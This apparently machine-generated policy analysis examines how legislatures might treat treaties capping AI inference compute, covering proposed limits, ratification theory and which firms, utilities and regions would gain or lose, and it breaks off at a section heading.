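# The domestic politics of ratifying limits on AI serving

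## What is a limit on AI serving, and what does ratifying one involve?

A limit on AI serving is a legal restriction on the computing power that companies and governments may use to run AI models. Researchers and campaigners have proposed such limits, mostly as part of an international agreement to slow the development of dangerous AI. No state has ratified one. If negotiators did agree on a limit, each government would still have to win approval at home, often from legislators who hear from chipmakers, cloud companies, unions and voters, and then pass laws to carry it out. Because there are no such votes to study yet, the analysis has to start from draft agreements and general theories of how legislatures treat costly treaties.

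### Training and serving

An AI company uses computing power to train models and to serve them. Training creates or improves a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output gets better. Serving, which engineers usually call inference, means running the finished model to answer users or to operate agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Mostly the same chips can do both. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A total in FLOP describes a training run well because the run ends, but serving continues as long as there are customers, so a rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is often more convenient.

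One answer takes little computation, but a large provider's answers together take a great deal. A model performs roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, a word or piece of a word, that it reads or writes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) assumes a model with half a trillion parameters and an exchange of 750 tokens, which takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, so a year of its answers needed nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, a level the largest training runs were approaching. The estimate is surely too low by now, because models that reason at length use many more tokens per request.

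Existing rules apply to training and impose no duties on serving. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ FLOP until it was revoked, and Britain has a looser, non-statutory version. Ansari (2026), who compares these rules in *Beyond Training*, regards the omission of serving as a gap because developers can now make a model more capable when it runs. They can have it draw many answers and keep the best, let it reason for longer, or wrap it in software that gives it tools and a memory. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but might take only 10²⁴ in one that does more work per answer. That hundredfold difference is illustrative, not measured, but if anything like it holds, developers could stay under a ceiling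 on training and still reach the abilities it was meant to limit.

Another reason to limit both training and serving comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. If a company trains a model that can do AI research, a ban on further large training runs will no longer contain the danger, because copies of that model can search for better algorithms just by running. Governments would then have to control serving, which Barnett thinks would be far harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, and no state could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore advises stopping before anyone trains such a model and letting people keep using the ones they have, partly because that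 makes a halt politically easier.

The case for a serving limit depends a good deal on whether the models that need one already exist. But people who worry about emissions or jobs can support a limit for other reasons. Bornstein and Bedi, for instance, want to cut the computation behind AI services to save energy and help smaller firms compete.

### The forms a limit can take

The most direct form is a serving cap in the strict sense, a ceiling on the total computing power that a country may use for serving in a year. A government would probably divide the total into permits that companies could trade, as in carbon markets. It could auction the permits and keep the money, or give them away by one of the usual methods, which Bornstein and Bedi set out. Under grandfathering, a company's allowance is *A* = γ × *H*, where *H* is its past use and γ is a fraction below one that shrinks the total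 over time. The companies that served the most before the cap therefore get the most permits. Under benchmarking, the regulator multiplies a company's current output by a standard for how much computing power each unit of output should need, with an adjustment for special cases. The number of permits therefore grows with output, so a treaty that copied this method from the carbon markets would set an efficiency rule rather than a fixed ceiling.

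A rate limit instead restricts how fast one cluster, or one connected AI system, may run. It does not limit how many such systems may run, so a company could not run one giant system above the limit, but it could run ten smaller ones below it. Most customers might never notice, but people trying to concentrate an enormous amount of computation on a single problem would, and that concentration is roughly what proponents of rate limits fear.

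A data center moratorium bill in the US Congress would freeze new capacity. A freeze stops construction but leaves existing use alone. It limits serving only loosely, because operators can move chips from training to serving and better software gets more answers out of the same data center. Use could therefore keep rising for some time after the last permit for a new site.

A tax cuts use by raising its price, so the legislature has to guess how much use will remain, whereas a cap fixes the quantity and lets the market set the price. The legislature also has to choose what to tax. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues for taxing tokens instead of FLOP, using the example of a company that halves the FLOP it needs to produce 1,000 tokens. Its FLOP tax halves as well, although the text displaces as much human work as before, while a token tax would stay the same.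 That is a good argument if the aim is to tax the work that AI displaces. But a FLOP tax better suits a treaty meant to hold down computing power, because it falls on the quantity that the treaty limits.

### What the proposals contain

Most proposals restrict training far more than serving. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. The four that give numerical thresholds would all ban training runs above some size, but only two of them would also ban running AI above some speed. Papers outside this comparison also focus on training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" for large training runs, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a ceiling on training when it examines how such an agreement might end.

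One of the two speed limits comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes adjustable limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for inference. The inference limit equals the full speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and applies to a single AI system, not to a company or country. Spread evenly over the day, the OpenAI traffic that Bornstein and Bedi describe needs around 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so it would have fitted under Aguirre's limit even if regulators had counted it all as one system. Aguirre wants to keep anyone from building a runaway superintelligence, and the inference limit is high enough that it would hardly have affected ordinary use in 2025.

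The other speed limit in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, from Miotti and colleagues, is ten times stricter, at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Their licensing starts much lower, at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. ControlAI, a campaign group, uses the same licensing threshold in a brief for policymakers. Its proposal would supervise serving without capping it, by requiring cloud providers and data centers above the threshold to get a licence, track their hardware and know who their customers are.

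The most detailed text is the full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI. The United States and China would lead it. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the scale of some leading models of 2025, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could keep running existing models, including the version of ChatGPT then available, as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody was using the chips for banned work.

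Serving could still shrink under this draft. If inspectors could not get enough assurance, the owner would have to power off the chips. The treaty's technical body could slow chips down to tell permitted serving from forbidden training. Its two-member council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". A legislator from a chipmaking district would correctly read that last clause as a limit on the growth of serving.

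Scher and colleagues leave serving mostly alone because "controls on inference would require more invasive measures". They also judged, in August 2025, that existing models did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Models have become much stronger since then. If that judgment no longer holds, then by their own reasoning, serving should be controlled too.

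The proposal closest to a cap on total use is *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as essentially an arms control deal between the United States and China. In the scenario, countries cap the production of robots and computing power at fourfold annual growth. Rodriguez and Cox's summary gives one doubling a year, which may refer to a different stage or measure of growth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes the mechanism, in which governments sell permits to the highest bidder, companies trade them, and the revenue pays for a citizen's dividend. The cap covers all computing power, including serving, but it is very high. By 2032 the United States alone may have the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, compared with the roughly 20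 million frontier AI chips worldwide that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from the research group Epoch AI. Permits are still expensive in the scenario because demand has grown even faster.

| Proposal | Limit on training | Limit on running models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s for one system |
| Miotti and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
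| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Existing models allowed under inspection; possible cap on chip production |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Joint US–China regulation | Growth of all computing power capped, with tradable permits |

The literature therefore contains almost nothing on caps that would constrain today's customers. Anyone asking how a legislature would treat such a cap has to infer the answer from similar cases.

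### Signature, ratification and implementation

When a president or minister signs a treaty, the state endorses the text. If the treaty is subject to ratification, as a cap on AI almost certainly would be, signing does not bind the state to the treaty's main duties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the state must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state formally consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, usually after a vote in the legislature. Most treaties enter into force only after enough states have ratified them.

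Implementation comes after that, and much of the fight may happen there. A legislature has to pass a law that defines serving, creates a register of chips, gives some agency a budget and sets penalties, because a treaty limit in FLOP/s doesn't specify what a cloud company in Virginia must file or whom it must pay. Scher and colleagues point to American precedents: Congress amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone, and passed a separate implementing law for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical weapons law passed in October 1998, about eighteen months after ratification in April 1997. Their own draft gives states 120 days from entry into force to find, list and gather their chip clusters. Unless the laws were ready beforehand, the United States would have to move several times faster than it did for chemical weapons, over the objections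 of a much richer industry. Scher and colleagues also suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes. Congress would then have to fund compensation for the owners.

Legislators who vote on ratification are also voting on how hard it will be to leave the treaty. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention's default rule that states cannot withdraw from a treaty with no withdrawal clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Finke recommends a clause that lets states withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is short compared with past agreements. Such a clause might make the limit easier for a wavering senator to support, but rival states would trust the limit less.

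### Three tools for predicting the vote

The political scientist Robert Putnam described treaty-making as a two-level game in "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" (1988). Negotiators bargain with foreign governments and also with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home whose consent the deal needs. Putnam called the deals that would win approval at home a side's win-set. An agreement is possible only where all sides' win-sets overlap. The size of a win-set depends on what domestic groups want, what they would lose without a deal, the rules of ratification (a two-thirds requirement shrinks it) and what negotiators can offer the undecided. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that the legislature will accept nothing more. If it is too small, the talks fail or one side signs a deal it cannot get ratified.

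Suppose negotiators express a serving cap as a multiple of this year's serving. The US Senate would approve any figure above 1.5, and Chinese leaders would accept any figure below 2 because they have fewer chips and do not want the American lead to grow. Any cap between 1.5 and 2 could then pass. If cloud companies persuade enough senators to hold out for 2.5, no figure is acceptable to both sides, even though nothing has changed between the two governments. A serious AI accident could make agreement possible again by making the absence of a deal look worse, and so could a payment to the regions that stand to lose from the cap.

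Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some domestic groups lobby much more than others. Lobbying for a law costs money, and everyone who favors the law benefits from it whether or not they helped. A person or company will therefore pay for lobbying only if its own share of the gain exceeds the cost. In a small group with large stakes, some member often gains enough to do so. In a large group where each member has little at stake, almost nobody does, even if the group's total stake is as big. Large groups do sometimes organize, usually because they also offer members something else, such as the services of a union.

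Some invented figures show how lopsided this could be for AI. Suppose a cap would cost five suppliers $20 billion each and 200 million users $500 each, a total of $100 billion for each group. A supplier would break even on a $100 million campaign that cut the chance of ratification by half a percentage point. The same half point is worth $2.50 to a user, which is hardly enough to justify the time it takes to write to a legislator. People who would be safer under the cap have as little incentive to act as users do, or less, because their benefit is a lower probability of something that has not happened. Suppliers can also do some of the users' organizing for them. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and warns that they may use their own models to persuade the public.

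In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many. Each combination tends to produce its own kind of politics.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | *Interest-group politics*: cloud companies and start-ups fight over a fixed stock of permits | *Entrepreneurial politics*: a ban on the largest training runs |
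| **Costs fall on many** | *Client politics*: a tax break for data centers, at all taxpayers' expense | *Majoritarian politics*: a small charge on all AI use that pays for public safety testing |

A ban on large training runs fits Wilson's entrepreneurial category fairly well. The direct burden falls on a handful of companies, everyone shares the safety benefit, and customers keep the models they already use. Wilson thought that such policies usually fail because the few who bear the burden fight hard while the public barely notices, but that they can pass when a skilled advocate uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s is the standard example. A binding cap on serving is harder to classify because its burden is concentrated on suppliers but also spread across users, who would face higher prices or longer waits. The safety benefits are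 still diffuse, so an advocate would have to rouse the same people whose service the cap makes worse.

Together, the theories predict strong, well-funded opposition to a serving cap and broad but weak support. However, suppliers may split, because those that hold permits can earn extra income when capacity is scarce. Some benefits may also be less diffuse than they look, if people who live beside a planned data center or expect to lose a job to an AI agent come to see the cap as protecting them. Barnett expects growing dependence on AI to make restraint unpopular, but allows that job losses and misuse could push opinion the other way.

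## Which companies would lose, and which would gain?

A serving cap would make permitted computing power scarce, so the companies that hold it could charge more. Economists call the extra income scarcity rent, which here means the gap between what customers pay and what serving costs when a legal limit holds the price up. The rent could be so large that some AI companies earn more under a cap than without one. Chipmakers could expect much less benefit, because they make their money when capacity grows.

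### What a cut in serving does to prices

Suppose AI companies together serve 100 units of computation a year at a price of 1, and each unit also costs them 1. If a cap cuts serving to 80 units, the price has to rise until customers want only 80. The size of the rise depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price goes up by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, customers buy *Q* = 100/*p*^ε units at price *p*, so the price rises to *p* = 1.25^(1/ε).

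With an elasticity of 0.5, the price rises to about 1.56. Revenue rises by a quarter to 125, even though companies do a fifth less work. Costs fall to 80, which leaves 45 in scarcity rent. With an elasticity of 2, customers cut back more readily, so the price rises only to 1.12. Revenue falls by about 11%, and the rent is small.

| Elasticity | New price | Revenue (was 100) | Scarcity rent | Loss to customers |
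|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 125 | 45 | 50 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 100 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 89 | 9 | 11 |

Customers lose a little more than the permit holders gain, because customers also go without 20 units that they valued at more than their cost. But most of what customers lose goes to whoever holds the permits, so companies may fight as hard over who gets the permits as over the cap.

AI companies already charge more than it costs to serve customers, unlike the companies in the example. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a median gross margin of 73%, meaning that a dollar of sales costs 27 cents to serve. With a unit cost of 0.27, the companies in the example make a gross profit of 73 before the cap. Under the cap, they make 103 if the elasticity is 0.5, but only 68 if it is 2, because they lose a large margin on every unit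 they can't sell. The cap leaves their profit unchanged at an elasticity of about 1.33. If they must pay for the idle capacity, as many have promised to do in long contracts, they save nothing by serving less and gain only if the elasticity is below 1.

Competing companies usually can't raise prices this way on their own, because any company that tried would lose customers to a rival. A cap legally gives them roughly the same benefit as a cartel.

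Many proposals would slow growth instead of cutting current use, which makes the possible gains and losses larger for everyone. Suppose a freeze holds serving at 100 units while demand doubles, so customers would buy 200 units at the old price of 1. With an elasticity of 2, the price rises by 41% and revenue is 141, compared with 200 without the freeze. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price quadruples and revenue reaches 400. That last figure is hard to believe, because customers facing a fourfold price would probably find alternatives that a constant elasticity leaves out. Still, a company that expects inelastic demand has reason to see a freeze as an opportunity.

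### How much customers would cut back

The relevant elasticity is how much total AI use changes when every supplier's price rises at once. The published estimates instead mostly measure how customers switch between models or between companies that host the same model.

Much of the data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to models from nearly every major AI company. *State of AI* (2026) compares models there and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use (an elasticity of about 0.05–0.07). This estimate is surely too low, because the expensive models are often better, and that difference in quality hides much of the response to price.

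Zhang and colleagues use the same marketplace but allow for each model's capability. They estimate an elasticity of 0.69 from price differences between models and 0.87 from occasions when a developer changed its own list price. Developers' margins imply higher figures, up to about 2. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these estimates comes from a price experiment. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above one, based on price differences among companies that host the same open model.

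These estimates include customers who switch from one model to a cheaper one, but under a cap every model would cost more, so there would be less to switch to. OpenRouter's buyers are also unusually sensitive to price, because they chose a marketplace that makes switching easy, while large firms with negotiated contracts buy elsewhere. Total demand is therefore probably less elastic than the estimates imply, and in the first months after a cap an elasticity near 0.5 is more plausible than 2.

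Demand probably responds more to price over several years. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts an elasticity above one because cheaper computation makes new applications worthwhile, but offers no measurement. OpenRouter's growth loosely fits this prediction. Its customers' usage rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 70% a year. Attributing all of that growth to lower prices would give an elasticity of nearly 3, which is far too high, because models also gained new abilities and OpenRouter attracted new customers.

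A cap adopted late may also raise prices and rents more than the same percentage cut adopted early. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that developers who are trying out ideas respond strongly to price, while companies that have built AI into their software respond weakly and users such as hospitals and robot operators hardly respond at all. As these less responsive users make up more of the market, a given loss of supply would raise the price more, as it does in electricity markets.

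Falling prices could hide some of this from voters. If the trend that Zhang and colleagues measured continued, it would cancel a 56% price rise in a little over four months. But developers rarely cut the prices of old models, so the trend comes almost entirely from new and better ones. A treaty that also limited training would therefore slow the fall in prices.

### Who collects the rent

The extra profit goes to whoever controls what the treaty makes scarce. If the treaty limits how many chips may run models, developers who rent chips have to bid against one another for the 80 units of capacity available. Rents rise until chip owners receive most of the increase in the price of AI services. If the treaty instead limits model output, such as the tokens each developer may sell, chip owners have capacity for 100 units but developers need only 80. Chip rents fall, and developers with output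 permits collect the higher price while paying less for hardware.

Cloud companies should prefer a limit on chips to a limit on model output, and either one to having no AI business at all. Developers without their own data centers should prefer the limit on output. Google could do well under either limit because it develops models and owns the chips that run them. A government that auctions the permits can take most of the extra profit that the limit creates.

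A limit on chips would make them scarce, and developers differ in how much of the resulting extra profit they could keep. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that companies hosting Meta's open Llama 3 models charged less than twice what it cost to rent the chips. Anyone can host an open model, so competition keeps the markup low, and nearly all the extra profit would go to the chip owners. A developer whose customers insist on its own closed model can bargain for a share.

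Chip owners were already profiting from a shortage in the autumn of 2026, without any cap. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand prices from October 1. An hour on an Nvidia H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50, and an hour on the newer B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%* (2026). Nebius's shares rose by more than 9% before the market opened. Owners can seldom raise the rent on computer hardware as old as the H100, which dates from 2022. Higher costs may account for part of the increase, because Nebius also raised what it charges for some memory by about 41%. Posted prices can also be higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised rate for an H100 at $3.53 in mid-October, well above the rate in actual transactions.

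In the first years, who gains from the higher value of chips would depend on existing leases. A developer with a long lease at a fixed price would keep paying the old rate, unless the chips' owner could end the lease early. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a contract that runs to May 2029. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of the company published by inter.capital. If chips were capped, SpaceX could therefore give notice and demand a higher price within three months.

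### Model developers

Anthropic's papers for its stock market listing show how much a developer can depend on growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases. That total excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated payments for computing power. At the third quarter's pace, the $895.4 billion alone equals about thirteen years of revenue. Growth had already slowed that quarter, and the company had returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

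Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic owes these sums whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. A limit on model output could therefore be ruinous, since Anthropic would owe rent on chips it wasn't allowed to use. A limit on chips could make the same leases valuable, at least for capacity already running. For data centers still under construction, the effect would depend on whether a government ban releases Anthropic from the contract. Anthropic does have time to adjust, since it has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

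Developers might also gain from a treaty because it would slow the race among them. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of what it loses, so a developer has to keep paying for new models to hold its place.

In their demand model, a large developer that stopped releasing models while everyone else continued would lose about 87% of its market share in a year. If all the developers of closed models stopped together, each would lose about 41%, because openly published models would keep improving and draw customers away. If the treaty also stopped open models, the loss should largely disappear. These figures describe customers who can switch easily, and others would leave more slowly. Even so, the figures show why a company might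 refuse to stop alone but accept a limit that also binds its rivals. Mowshowitz finds roughly this position in Anthropic's papers, where the company treats slowing down as something for the whole industry to do.

The same papers also contain a reason for Anthropic to oppose a treaty. Mowshowitz reads them as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An agreement to prevent dangerous AI would probably forbid using AI this way. Anthropic would still be a large software supplier, but its investors put in money expecting much more.

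Smaller developers might value protection from newcomers. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, shares in its competitor Zhipu fell by 35.1% over the days of the market's reaction, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Shares in Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which also develop models but have other large businesses, did not fall significantly. The paper does not separate the effect of the release from that of other news, which may have caused some of Zhipu's fall. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if investors feared a new supplier charging the same price. Under a cap with permits based on past use, a newcomer with an excellent model would have to buy permits to serve it, perhaps from the companies whose customers it hoped to take.

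### Cloud companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their full-year plans at $720–740 billion, with Amazon at $220 billion, Google at about $200 billion, Microsoft at $170 billion and Meta at about $140 billion. AI is the reason this spending has grown so fast, though not all of it is for AI.

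A cap on chips would protect the value of what these companies already have and spare them the cost of outbuilding one another. Some of their shareholders might welcome this. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reported that Amazon's shares fell in October 2026 even though its cloud business was growing. If a treaty stopped all four companies from expanding, none would have to fear losing customers to the other three by holding back.

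But they own a lot of new and unfinished capacity. By Fitzgerald's count, the four have spent just over $2 trillion on capital projects in total, about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. Chips in a data center that opens after the cap takes effect might never get permission to run. Permits based on past use would make this worse, because a site that opened last month has hardly any. The treaty's date for measuring past use could therefore be worth billions to a company that is still building, and the choice of date would set cloud companies against each other.

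A cap on model output offers much less to companies that lease out data centers. They would still receive payments under existing leases, but as those expired, they would have to compete for customers to fill half-empty buildings. They could move some chips to training, if the treaty allowed it, or to other computing work, but few other customers need hardware this expensive.

### Chipmakers and their suppliers

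Chipmakers sell additions to the world's stock of chips, so their sales depend on how fast the stock grows. If a stock of 100 chips doubles in a year while a fifth of the old chips wear out, buyers need 100 chips for growth and 20 for replacement, or 120 in all. If a treaty freezes the stock, they need only the 20 replacements, and sales fall by five-sixths even if no working chips are switched off. Slowing growth from 100% to 50% cuts sales from 120 to 70, a drop of 42%.

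The first years of a freeze could be worse than this. In a stock that has been doubling every year, nearly all the chips are new. If a chip lasts five years, the ones due for replacement this year were bought when the stock was about a thirtieth of its present size, so only about 3 of the 100 need replacing. Sales would fall by about 97%.

Chipmakers' sales also depend on how the treaty counts capacity. If it counts chips, owners will want to replace old ones with faster ones, and chipmakers will keep a good business in upgrades. If it counts FLOP/s, a faster chip uses more of the allowance, so the only reason to upgrade early is to save electricity or space.

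A cap on serving alone would hurt chipmakers less than the freeze in the example, because developers could still buy chips for training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close to that freeze, since it limits chip production to replacements and only modest expansion. *AI 2040: Plan A* would let computing power grow fourfold a year at one stage, faster than the doubling assumed here, so chipmakers would then lose sales only if demand would otherwise have grown even faster.

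Nvidia has the most to lose. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers, and net income of $65.3 billion. If data center sales fell by five-sixths, Nvidia would lose about $90 billion in revenue a quarter. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of that quarter's data center sales, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. If they cut their orders in the same proportion, they would save about $50 billion of the $90 billion that Nvidia lost each quarter.

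Nvidia has also increased its purchase commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The goods Nvidia sold in the quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the supply commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate. If a treaty stopped the expansion, Nvidia would have to accept parts it couldn't sell or pay to get out of the contracts.

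Those contracts give some protection to Nvidia's suppliers, including TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that manufactures its most advanced chips, and memory makers such as SK Hynix and Micron. Their orders would collapse too once the contracts ran out or Nvidia renegotiated them. They also make parts for phones and ordinary computers, but factories built for the AI boom would be too large for that business.

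The stock market has reacted once to the idea that AI might need fewer chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025 and said that it had trained its models unusually cheaply. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that share prices moved mostly between January 24 and 27, after outside analyses had circulated. Nvidia lost 17% of its value on January 27 alone. Market commentators attributed part of the market's fall to the efficiency claims. Investors who feared lower demand were wrong, because developers went on to buy far more chips than before, which a treaty would prohibit.

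So chipmakers should fear a freeze more than the owners of existing capacity do. Nvidia's conduct fits this. It has committed itself to further growth through its supply contracts and told investors to expect about $130 billion in revenue the next quarter. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, said that its "ambition has never been greater". Nebius's price rise fits too, since it shows an owner of chips profiting from a shortage. The large cloud companies fit less well. They own more AI capacity than anyone, yet they are spending record sums to end the shortage. This may only show that none of them can risk stopping alone. But as long as they have so much under construction, they are likely to side with Nvidia, and a freeze will look better to them if construction slows.

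### Firms that use AI

For business customers, a cap is mainly a price increase, and the harm depends on AI's share of their costs. If the price rose to 1.56 times its earlier level and usage stayed the same, a manufacturer that spends 1% of its revenue on AI would pay another 0.56% of revenue. A start-up that resells AI as a coding assistant and spends half of its revenue on tokens would pay another 28% of revenue, so it would have to raise its own prices or close.

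Makers of coding tools are probably the most exposed group. Programming accounts for half of the use that OpenRouter classifies, and coding agents are among the marketplace's largest applications. By Olson's logic, these companies are also the business users most likely to organize against a cap.

A firm can pass on a higher cost more easily when its competitors face it too, as they would within one country. But a software exporter whose foreign rivals operate outside the treaty could not raise its prices without losing sales, so it has reason to oppose the cap or to insist that more countries join.

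### Firms that compete with AI

Outsourcing companies, staffing agencies, publishers and tutoring services sell work that AI can increasingly do. A cap that makes AI more expensive ought to help them, and share prices are some evidence of how much. Chegg, an American homework-help company, lost nearly half its market value in one day in May 2023 after its management said ChatGPT was hurting growth.

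An event study does this more systematically, by comparing a share's return around a news event with the return that its past behavior would predict. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looks at eight companies that are paid to maintain and modernize old computer systems, sixteen financial firms that depend on such systems, and seven software or infrastructure firms for comparison. Around February 24, 2026, which the paper treats as the date the market validated AI agents, being one of the eight vendors was associated with a return about 2.6 percentage points lower over three trading days. With a standard error of 1.3 points, the result is borderline statistically significant, and it rests on few companies and one date. It also captures only what investors learned in those days, because share prices already reflected any damage they expected.

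*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines American companies' shares around the releases of 29 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Before each release, it sorts the companies by how closely their shares had moved with AI over the previous thirteen weeks. Around the releases, shares in the companies most closely tied to AI did better than shares in those least tied to it. Investors seem to think a new model favors the most closely tied companies over the least, and a cap might reverse some of that. But the comparison gives only the difference between the groups, so it doesn't show that any company lost money to AI.

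A new model lets AI do things it could not do before, whereas a cap leaves those abilities in place and raises the price of using them, so a cap would not simply reverse the effects of a release. Customers will first give up the uses that were barely worth paying for. Suppose an AI agent does $50 worth of clerical work for $1 in tokens. If the price rises to $1.56, the client still saves more than $48 and has no reason to go back to the outsourcing company. A 20% cut in serving would end a lot of idle chatting and experimental software long before it helped call centers. To protect exposed firms, a cap would have to be very deep or ban particular uses outright.

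Many of these firms are also AI customers. An outsourcing company uses AI to handle its clients' paperwork with fewer staff, while those clients consider using AI themselves and dropping the company. Suppose the company has $1 billion in annual revenue, spends $40 million on AI and makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If the price of AI rises to 1.56 times its earlier level and the company uses as much as before, it pays $22.5 million more. To come out ahead, it needs the cap to save contracts worth more than $112 million a year, or about 11% of its revenue. A company that has barely adopted AI would need to save fewer contracts. One that has rebuilt its business around AI may end up lobbying alongside AI developers, even though their products threaten it.

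## What would utilities, electricity customers and data center regions gain or lose?

A serving cap would limit AI's electricity use, or at least slow its growth. Utilities, their customers and local governments all have money at stake in that growth, but they don't all want it. Utilities profit when they build for data centers. Their other customers may pay more during construction, and more still if a cap stops it partway. Some counties depend heavily on tax revenue from data centers, while many towns don't want data centers at all.

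### How utilities profit from growth

A regulated utility makes its profit mainly on what it builds. State regulators let it charge customers roughly what it spends on fuel and wages, plus a return on the money its investors have put into plants and wires. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a new plant, borrowing half and raising the rest from shareholders. If regulators allow a 10% return on equity, the shareholders earn $50 million in the first year. Those earnings shrink as customers pay off the plant, so a utility that wants rising profits has to keep building.

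American Electric Power (AEP), which serves customers from Virginia to Texas, raised its five-year investment plan to $100 billion in October, partly to serve data centers (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). The plan was $78 billion in May, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). At the rates in the example, the extra $22 billion is worth $1.1 billion a year to shareholders. AEP also has contracts for 84 gigawatts (GW) of large new loads, including a 10.4 GW data center in Ohio.

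Shareholders would lose less than these figures if a cap came before construction, because they would keep their money and could invest it elsewhere. If they could earn 8% on something equally risky, each canceled $1 billion project would cost them only the extra two percentage points on the $500 million they would have put in, or $10 million a year. They could lose the whole $500 million if the cap came after construction and regulators refused to let the utility recover it. Utilities therefore have reason to oppose any cap, but much more reason to oppose a sudden one.

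### Who pays if the load never comes

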